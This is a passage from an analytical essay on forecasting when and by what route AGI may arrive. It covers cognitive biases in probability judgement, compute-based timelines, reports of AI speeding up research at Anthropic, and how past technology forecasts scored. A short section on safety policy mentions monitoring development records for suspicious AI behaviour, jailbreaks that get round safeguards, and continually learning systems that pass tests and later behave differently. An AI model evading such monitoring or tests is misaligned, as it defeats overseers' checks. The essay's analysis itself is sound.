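Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. In their data, though, the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same shortened tree. Part of that difference could be chance, because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still didn't adjust fully.

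In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Similarly, a person who can think of only one way to build AGI, and doubts it will work, may conclude that nobody will build AGI for a long time.

The last column of the table comes from other participants' estimates, not garage records, so it shows that people's answers were inconsistent but not how often batteries really fail. The students with the full tree may have been wrong too, perhaps because seeing "mischief" in print made them overestimate vandalism.

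### Explanations for the neglect

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may think of them but put them in another category, such as filing a loose ignition wire under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The researchers varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. They concluded that failure to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories added to the problem.

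All three explanations could apply to AGI forecasts. A forecaster might not think of a route, might file an unfamiliar one under "deep learning" because no other label fits, or might assume the experts have already listed every serious route. Only the second, mislabeling, could be harmless, since a strange new kind of neural network arguably is deep learning.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest instead that people typically start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little. Each category would start at about 14% in a list of seven and 25% in a list of four. The probability people assign to a category would then depend partly on how the list's writer happened to divide the possibilities. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, found support for this effect, but it depended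 more on context than the researchers had expected.

Equal shares can't be the whole explanation for the car experiment. Someone who started at 25% for "other" and moved part of the way towards 46.8% would end up between the two, but the students gave 14%, and all three groups with shortened trees were below 25%. Still, the idea is a reason to be careful about writing a longer list as the remedy. If people start from equal shares, a forecaster who adds ten exotic routes to AGI will probably give them too much probability in total.

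### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. Naming the particular cases that A covers, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase s(A), even though it doesn't change what A means. "Death from an accident" brings less to mind than "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident".

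*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but received 69% in total. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

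The two original diagnoses together started at 50%, and so did everything else, so in the formula's terms they had equal support. After unpacking, everything else had about 2.2 times as much support as the two diagnoses (69 divided by 31), even though the doctors had learned nothing new about the patient.

Doctors in a study by Redelmeier and colleagues seem to have given too little weight to alternatives that nobody had spelled out. The researchers divided 52 doctors in Tel Aviv into four groups and asked each group how likely a different outcome was for a man recovering from a heart attack, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four average probabilities added up to 164%. But when 149 medical students judged either the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay or the probability that he would die during it, the averages added up to 99%. If people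 simply exaggerated the probability of whatever they were asked about, the second total should also have been well over 100%.

This result doesn't always hold. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people assign to two opposite possibilities can add up to more or less than 100%, which support theory doesn't allow. They extend the theory to cover such cases.

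If separate panels each judged the chances of scaled-up LLMs, world models and brain-like learning, their answers could easily total more than 100%, even without counting unlisted routes. The Metaculus forecast of 95% for deep learning may also depend on its wording. Naming several of the routes that count as a "no" would probably lower the figure, though naming a dozen kinds of neural network might raise it again. The experiments are a reason to distrust the exact number, but they don't show that it is too high.

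The error is also harder to correct with AGI than with the car. Every driver has heard of flat batteries, so the students had overlooked something they already knew, and a reminder would have helped. Nobody can remind a forecaster of a method that no one has conceived, and no group can be given the full list to show how large the error is. The nearest substitute is the record of how often past technologies arrived by routes that forecasters had missed. There is some reason to expect a larger error with AGI, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking affects judgments of probability more than judgments of frequency. The students judged a frequency in 100 cases, while forecasters must judge the probability of a single event, the arrival of the first AGI.

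### Can an unnamed possibility guide action?

A critic could accept all this and still find it useless, because nobody can fund, regulate or test the safety of a method that isn't on any list. The objection "it might be something we haven't thought of" can also be raised against any forecast, including a forecast that AGI will come by an unexpected route.

Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to act on a possibility when somebody names it. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible, but this general warning evidently had less effect than naming specific conditions.

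But some decisions depend only on how likely it is that AGI will arrive by a route nobody has named. A law that covers only systems trained with enormous amounts of computation would not apply to an AGI trained on a single gaming card, but a law based on what systems can do would. A legislator can choose between these laws without knowing anything about the missing method. Likewise, a safety institute that is 95% sure the present route will lead to AGI can reasonably put nearly all its staff on LLMs, while one that is 60% sure should keep more people on work that would apply to any capable system.

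Forecasters can also try to make the list longer. Sample argues that unconceived alternatives raise a question about what scientists owe us, whatever the reasons for their past failures. For AI, this might mean that public funders should pay for some research that resembles nothing the leading companies are doing. Most of that research would fail, but people could test and prepare for any method it produced.

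The complaint that this argument works against any forecast is partly right. The argument is weak against a forecast that a half-built bridge will open next year, because engineers have built thousands of bridges by the same method. It is much stronger against a forecast of something nobody has built, especially decades ahead. Anyone who uses the argument should also say what would change their estimate, because an estimate that no evidence would change is not really a forecast. If an LLM-based system spent a year in an unfamiliar job and learned it as well as a person would, the estimated chance of an unlisted route should fall sharply. It should rise if LLMs, world models and brain-like systems all stopped improving for several years.

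## The case that arrival can be forecast without knowing the route

People can sometimes predict roughly when they will be able to do something before anyone has invented the method. Muehlhauser (2015), who reviewed AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, argued that over the long term a technology's abilities are probably easier to forecast than the methods that supply them, because economic and other incentives are stronger for abilities. For example, people who buy computers want more calculation for their money and mostly don't care how the chip works. When one design stops improving, they will pay for another, so the price of computation can keep falling through several changes of design that nobody foresaw.

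Muehlhauser therefore defined his target, high-level machine intelligence, without mentioning a method. A machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations the US government lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Either an enlarged LLM or a copied brain with a robot body could meet this definition.

The argument is weaker for AGI than for computation. Engineers could extrapolate from decades of falling computation prices, but AGI has no price history. A strong incentive doesn't guarantee a date either, as the long search for a cure for dementia shows. Muehlhauser's forecast also depended partly on methods. In 2015 he was confident that his target was more than ten years away, partly because he had listed what AI lacked, such as long-term memory, and guessed at the shortest path to it. That prediction held, at least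 by his demanding definition. But his 70% range ran from about 10 to 120 years, so he was still very uncertain about the date even with the method left open.

### Dating AGI from the brain

The best-known forecasts of this kind use the human brain as a benchmark. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain does, extends the trend in the price of computation, and finds the year when that amount becomes affordable.

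Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in 1998 that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do what the retina does with an image. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to be that fast in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a figure of about 10¹⁶ a second in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020, and that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

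A machine as fast as a brain still has to learn, so in a 2020 draft report Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train one. One of her estimates was the computation a single brain does while it grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was the computation done by all nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave weight to these and several estimates in between, allowed for better algorithms and larger budgets, and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy.

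A simplified version shows how such a forecast works. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. That is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, with the price halving every 1.8 years or so. Suppose a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second and learns for 30 years, which is about a billion seconds. Its lifetime total is then 10²⁴ operations, which would have cost about $670,000 in 2025. Suppose also that AGI arrives when a lifetime's computation costs $1 million. The date is

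year = 2025 + 1.8 × log₂(cost in 2025 / $1 million)

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Cost in 2025 | Year the cost reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | $67,000 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | $6.7 million | 2030 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $67 million | 2036 |

Because prices fall exponentially, a tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only six years, which makes the method more robust than it first appears. But estimates differ by many factors of ten. At the same rate, the gap between Cotra's figures for a lifetime and for evolution would move the date by about a century. The budget matters just as much as the estimate. A company willing to spend $1 billion could have afforded every row of the table in 2025.

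### How the brain forecasts have done

Moravec was about right on hardware. A gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599 performs roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a precision commonly used to train neural networks. Kurzweil was too optimistic, since that card still gives about a hundredth of the computation per dollar that he expected by 2020.

Cheap hardware didn't produce AGI. Training GPT-3 took about as much computation as the commenter equated with a human lifetime, but GPT-3 was nowhere near able to do most people's jobs. GPT-4 took far more and wasn't AGI either. Muehlhauser had anticipated this problem. Good algorithms can make up for slow hardware and vice versa, so hardware alone doesn't determine when AGI will arrive, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. Forecasters added years for the difficulty of software,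 but as far as he could tell, they chose the number by gut feeling.

Even so, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much better than it did in 2005, because chatbots have already passed some versions of the conversation test. He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, so his date looks reasonable even though his route looks doubtful, as Muehlhauser's argument would lead us to expect. This is only one case, though, and conversation proved easier to achieve than general ability.

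Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. That already looks too slow, since Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. A forecaster who avoids choosing a method can therefore still be wrong by decades by misjudging how fast methods in general improve.

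Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and they call for independent tests of the most influential models. Expert surveys that agree with these forecasts may not be independent evidence for them. Muehlhauser noted that experts had known Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations for years and may have taken their own dates from them.

### Alexander's argument from past breakthroughs

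In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander makes a forecast that doesn't rely on an estimate of the brain. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that LLMs can't become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take. He lists the landmarks that led to today's systems, including multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and written chains of reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years away.

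The rule assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the interval between one advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that at least three quarters of the interval has passed, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already gone. More generally, if the last advance was *a* years ago, the chance that the next comes within *t* years is

P = t / (t + a)

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and for deep learning. The rest of the table follows from the formula.

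| Last advance of this size | Years ago in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

He concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should still give it a 25% chance of appearing within about five years. This is a good reply to people who say that LLMs are a dead end and that AGI must therefore be far off. But by the same rule, the last column gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 27 years. The estimate also depends heavily on how large an advance AGI needs, which experts dispute. And the next large advance may not be enough, since AGI might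 take two or three.

Alexander thinks the rule underestimates the speed of progress. Easy discoveries run out, but a field usually gains researchers as it grows, and AI has gained them exceptionally fast. He also expects little delay between a discovery and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use existing data centres.

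His other argument is that a new method would probably start where LLMs stop and improve at the same rate, so the trend in LLMs may give the right date for advanced AI even if LLMs never reach it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine. When propellers reached their limit, jets replaced them and the record kept rising. Reasoning models are a smaller example from AI, because they kept scores rising when many people thought that scaling text prediction was reaching its limit.

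The airspeed record also shows how such a trend can end. By Alexander's account, the record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster engine. AI is unlikely to lose funding for that reason while companies expect AGI to be so profitable. But a trend that has continued through three changes of method may still end at the fourth if nobody finds a better method in time. Alexander accepts that every such trend flattens eventually, but he objects when people assume it is about to happen. Forecasters of solar power, for example, wrongly predicted year after year that growth would level off.

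### Replies from Byrnes's side

Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, rather than start at the level LLMs have reached, so extending the trend in LLM scores would not give its arrival date. The falling price of computation wouldn't give the date either. If the method needed about 2 × 10²² operations, as his estimate seems to imply, the computation would have cost only about $13,000 in 2025. The hardware would have been affordable for years, so the date would depend entirely on when somebody had the idea.

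Alexander could answer that a weak version of the algorithm would appear first and give some warning. One reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests why companies might not bother with it. If an assistant learned continually but a hundred times more slowly than a person, an employer would have to demonstrate a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and correct the same mistake 200 times. Nobody would buy that, so such systems might earn nothing until they learned almost as fast as people. This is a serious problem for the idea that progress would continue at the same rate. It applies less to a hybrid, which could use an LLM's existing knowledge while its new way of learning was still poor.

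Another reader thought continual learning was missing mostly for economic reasons. Companies replace their models every few months, so there is little point in teaching one model on the job when its successor would have to start again. If scaling stopped improving models, companies would put far more effort into continual learning. But if Byrnes is right about continual learning, more effort on LLMs would not help, and companies would need a different approach.

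Alexander's "few months of confusion" may be about right for trying out methods that have already been proposed, but it seems too short if nobody has proposed the decisive one. The wait could then last as long as his own use of Lindy's Law implies.

But the companies may not be waiting for scaling to stall. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a handful of researchers who have already left leading AI companies to look for other approaches. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman betting that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved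 on its predecessors. Marcus treats this as a retreat. An early search contradicts Alexander's premise that the search will begin only when scaling fails, but it supports his conclusion, because a search that has already begun should end sooner.

### Can AI speed up the search?

Altman suggested looking for the new architecture with AI's help. If AI doubled the speed of the search from now on, Alexander's nine years would become four and a half. The best evidence on whether such a speedup is realistic comes from Anthropic, and it changed considerably in autumn 2026.

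Anthropic reported in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though the company's own models made the ratings. A larger share need not mean faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, had already been crossed in July.

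METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then gave a higher estimate, after an investigation that included data on unreleased models. Its main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

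This surprised some people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its doubling threshold, but Zinner points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

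There are good reasons not to treat 1.9 as precise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. In informal polls, staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests either that staff greatly overestimated their gains or that faster individual work does little to reduce a company's other delays, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

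Economists and technologists also disagree about whether the acceleration can last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out both sides. Ramez Naam argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes more resources. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields a computer can check the answer and the model can practise thousands of times. He points out that in mathematics, models went from unreliable addition to a celebrated proof within about three years.

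Patel's comparison is fairly convincing for improvements to existing systems but less so for a new learning method. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI predicts well within an accepted framework but isn't set up to replace the framework with a simpler one, as James Clerk Maxwell did for electricity and magnetism. In practice, an automated search also usually keeps whatever scores best after a short trial. A brain-like learner, as Byrnes describes it, would score badly in every short trial, so the search could discard that method even if it were the right one.

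Anthropic's figures measure how fast its models improve, not how they came to improve, so they can't settle this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He also says Anthropic withheld details of what was driving the speed-up, partly so that rivals couldn't copy them. Outsiders can therefore see that progress is faster, but not whether a new learning method is part of the reason.

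### What a date leaves out

Someone who trusts the trend and predicts AGI in 2035 still can't say who will build it, because that depends on how much computation the method needs. If it needed only a lifetime's computation, which costs $670,000 in the worked example, thousands of organisations could try, including university departments. If it needed a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4, it would cost about $13 billion at 2025 prices, and only a few companies and governments could pay for it.

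We could also know when AGI will arrive without knowing how suddenly it will come. Alexander and Byrnes could agree on 2035 and still disagree about whether anyone would notice anything unusual in 2034. Even a company that watches the trend from inside may learn of a change late. Zinner found that Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened.

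Laws often rest on an unstated assumption about the route. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. These thresholds suit the present route because the most capable models have generally used the most computation, but Byrnes's AGI would use about 500 times less than the European threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk, but it would first have to know about them. Its guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video to identify general-purpose models, and a system of LeCun's kind might not have that ability.

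Anthropic's policy is less tied to one method. A model of any kind would also cross its threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. Some of the policy's safety plans would remain much more useful than others if the route changed. Recording all critical development work and searching the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI would be useful whatever the company was building. The plan to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model round its safeguards, depends more on the route. Developers usually test for jailbreaks before release and assume that the weights will then stay fixed, but a system that kept learning on the job could pass every test and behave quite differently a few months later.

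## How past technology forecasts scored

If abilities are easier to forecast than methods, as Muehlhauser argued, past forecasts of abilities should have come true more often than forecasts of methods. Several researchers have counted how many past technology forecasts came true. The shares they found range from 14% to almost 90%, largely because they defined success differently.

Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped only a little, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology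 itself.

This weakens the case for settling the dispute about routes to AGI by asking who knows most about AI. It isn't decisive, since an engineer in 1900 had far less data to go on than an AI researcher has now. The finding about effects is probably easier to apply. *AI 2027* predicts both politics and technical progress, and given this record we should trust its political predictions less than its technical ones.

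### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding work of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that fewer than half arrived in time.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A rating of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The pervasive business use of computers was among the four best-rated forecasts. Two of the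 four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years.

Averaging the ratings can produce odd results. If seven judges rated a forecast 2 and the eighth rated it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four judges rated it 1 and four rated it 3, it would pass even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but he doubts another method would change the overall results much.

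Muehlhauser is more worried about how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. If they meant that 90–95 of the 100 would come true, they were very overconfident. Muehlhauser also considers a more charitable reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. Even then, at least 58 of the 100 (65% of 90) should have come true.

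He leans towards the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities as high as 83%, so they presumably gave the 100 "very likely" innovations higher probabilities than that.

The 45% score is still hard to judge, because a list of 100 safe predictions would have scored much higher but been much less useful. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was, so we can't tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious.

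### Why forecasts about computing did better

Albright sorted the list's 100 forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50%. These percentages are based on few forecasts. The average field had about 11, so 80% would mean about nine correct.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communications had visibly been getting more capable and cheaper for years. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends and ask what people would do with the improved technology, whereas hibernation had no comparable trend. Albright thinks such trends also sustain themselves, since falling costs let more people experiment, and their inventions create more demand.

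Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar pattern. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if anyone in any country had a fully tested system, was selling one, or was using one, even as an experiment. The average was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti think the reasons for this gap are far from obvious, but we would expect it if Albright is right.

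His explanation partly applies to AI. The falling price of computation is one of the trends he had in mind, and Epoch's index and METR's time horizons have also risen fairly steadily, so forecasts that extend those trends by a few years should do better than most technology forecasts. AGI is harder to forecast because nobody knows how far the trends would have to continue to reach it. Businesses in 1967 were already using computers, and it was fairly clear that more would as prices fell, but experts disagree about whether continuing the current trends is enough for AGI.

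### Partial credit in Japan's national surveys

Japan probably has the best long record of technology forecasts. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when particular advances will happen over roughly the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Many move towards the majority when they do.

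*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels later judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true fully or partly. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), reports how the topics stood about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey published | Year of judgement | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
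|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't show that Japanese experts got worse, because the survey topics changed. Later surveys had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. Their topics were also further in the future. The institute classed 24% of the topics in the first survey as short-term, but under 2% in the fifth.

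*未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a later follow-up by the same institute, 未来工学研究所, examined 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had been at least partly realised. A topic could count as partly realised if its definition was unclear but something like it had happened to some extent.

Yokoo explains that the panels in her review didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say when something had happened. The 70% figure is therefore not the chance that a technology arrives on time. Kott and Perconti cite a stricter 2013 review, in which Fye and colleagues did check dates. A forecast succeeded only if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would fail if the technology arrived in 2003, although Kott and Perconti would have given it full marks.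 Only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed this test, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones.

### Goals that a different technology met

When a predicted development had not happened, the Japanese panels recorded why. The most common reason was technical difficulty, but another was that an alternative technology had appeared. These records are the closest any of these reviews comes to assessing whether technologies arrived by the route experts predicted.

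In the 1992 survey, for example, experts expected that by 2004 many cars would navigate with a fibre-optic gyrocompass, which detects turns by sending light round a coil of glass fibre. Car navigation did become common in Japan, but it relied mainly on satellites. The experts also expected an international network of ISDN, a digital telephone service, to reach nearly every country by 2004. In the 1987 survey, experts predicted wide use by 1997 of optical cards holding more than 10 gigabits, for uses such as digital books. The panel recorded all three forecasts as failures because of an alternative technology.

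A topic from 1971 predicted a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. Yokoo lists it among the successes, together with other services that people now use over the Internet, although none of the surveys she describes mentioned the Internet by name. The forecasters of 1971 and 1992 both failed to predict that the Internet would be the route, but only the 1992 ISDN topic was wrong as a result, because it named a particular network instead of describing a service.

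In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30% of the unrealised communications topics failed because an alternative technology emerged, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, 横尾 (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*. This reason was less common in other fields, though the English version seems to apply the 30% figure to all unrealised topics. If communications topics failed about as often as the rest, about 70% of them came true at least partly, and roughly 9% failed because of an alternative technology (30% of the 30% that failed). So, of the communications goals that somebody met, at least one in nine or so (9 out of 79) was met by a technology other than the one in the forecast.

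That figure is rough. It assumes that the alternative always did the job the experts had in mind, and sometimes it may not have. But the true share could be much higher, because the figure leaves out every success like the hotel bookings, where an unforeseen method arrived and nobody recorded it.

Some forecasters seem to have learned to name fewer methods. From 1987 to 2005, the surveys included a forecast of large amorphous silicon solar cells that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Nobody had made one by 2009, and the next survey covered cheap, large thin-film cells with the same efficiency but didn't specify the material, so any of several materials could make the forecast come true. Forecasts that leave the method open can still fail. Every survey from 1977 to 1992 included a forecast of an effective way to stop cancer from spreading, without specifying how. Each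 time, the experts expected it in about 15 to 20 years, and those in the 2009 survey still didn't expect it until 2023.

The surveys were also poor at predicting breakthroughs. The 1971 survey predicted that researchers would be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. They answered just before researchers announced, in February 1997, that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames these misses partly on the Delphi method, which reports the median answer and so hides the minority whose forecasts are more accurate. The Metaculus median of 95% for deep learning similarly hides the forecasters who doubt that route.

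### Scoring the ability and the route separately

When a forecast names a method, we can divide the chance that it comes true into two parts:

P(ability arrives by the predicted route) = P(ability arrives) × P(predicted route, if the ability arrives)

Most of these reviews estimate something like the first part, the share of predicted abilities that arrive. A forecaster who wants to know how AGI will arrive, assuming it does, needs the second part, the share of those abilities that arrive by the expected method. If 80% of predicted abilities in computing arrived, and half of those arrived by the expected method, forecasters would score 80% on abilities but only 40% on abilities and routes together. Albright's result is compatible with almost any value for the second part.

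Three of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts show the difference.

| Forecast for 2000 | Did people have the ability? | Did it come by the stated route? |
|---|---|---|
| Pervasive business use of computers | Yes | No route stated |
| Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" | Mostly | Partly |
| Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and generating power | Yes, and in 1967 too | No |

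The judges gave the forecast about business computers one of their best ratings, and it deserved one. In 1967 a business computer was usually a large machine that many people shared. By 2000 most office workers had a small one of their own, built around a microprocessor, a component first sold in 1971. Kahn and Wiener didn't say what form business computers would take, so this change didn't lower their rating. If they had added "through terminals connected to a central machine", they would have been right about the ability but largely wrong about the route.

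The communication forecast is more impressive. By 2000, laser light in glass fibres carried most long-distance traffic, a fair match for "lasers and light pipes", while satellites carried only a little. The forecast got the route roughly right but left out packet switching, the technique of cutting messages into small pieces that travel separately, on which the Internet depends. The ability was less complete than the rating suggests, because most homes that were online in 2000 still used slow telephone modems.

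The judges put nuclear explosives among the four worst forecasts. Kahn and Wiener predicted their use for digging, mining and generating power, but people could already do all three by other means, so only the method was new. The Soviet Union did set off more than a hundred nuclear explosives for industrial purposes, but the practice died out. If Kahn and Wiener had predicted only "cheaper ways to move large amounts of earth", the judges might well have counted the forecast as correct.

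Kott and Perconti's military forecasts name methods more often. One says that a tank shell will be laser-guided, and another that a combat aircraft will use tilting rotors. The forecasts' high average score suggests that experts can often predict a method as well as an ability, at least when engineers already know the method and mainly have to develop it. Laser-guided bombs, for instance, had been in use since the Vietnam War. This gives some support to people who expect the present route to succeed, because they too are predicting further development of something that already works. It is less relevant to a route that depends on a discovery.

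Even so, Kott and Perconti removed some of the information about routes before they scored the forecasts. Some of the original authors had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if a particular line of research made enough progress. Kott and Perconti replaced such statements with a plain assertion that the technology would be available. This made the forecasts easier to compare, but a forecast would still have got full marks if the research had failed and engineers had reached the same result in another way.

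### Wording, judges and missing forecasts

Vague wording makes forecasts of both the ability and the route harder to prove wrong. Albright's judges disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe almost anything. The communication forecast qualified its route with "perhaps", so nobody can show that the route was wrong.

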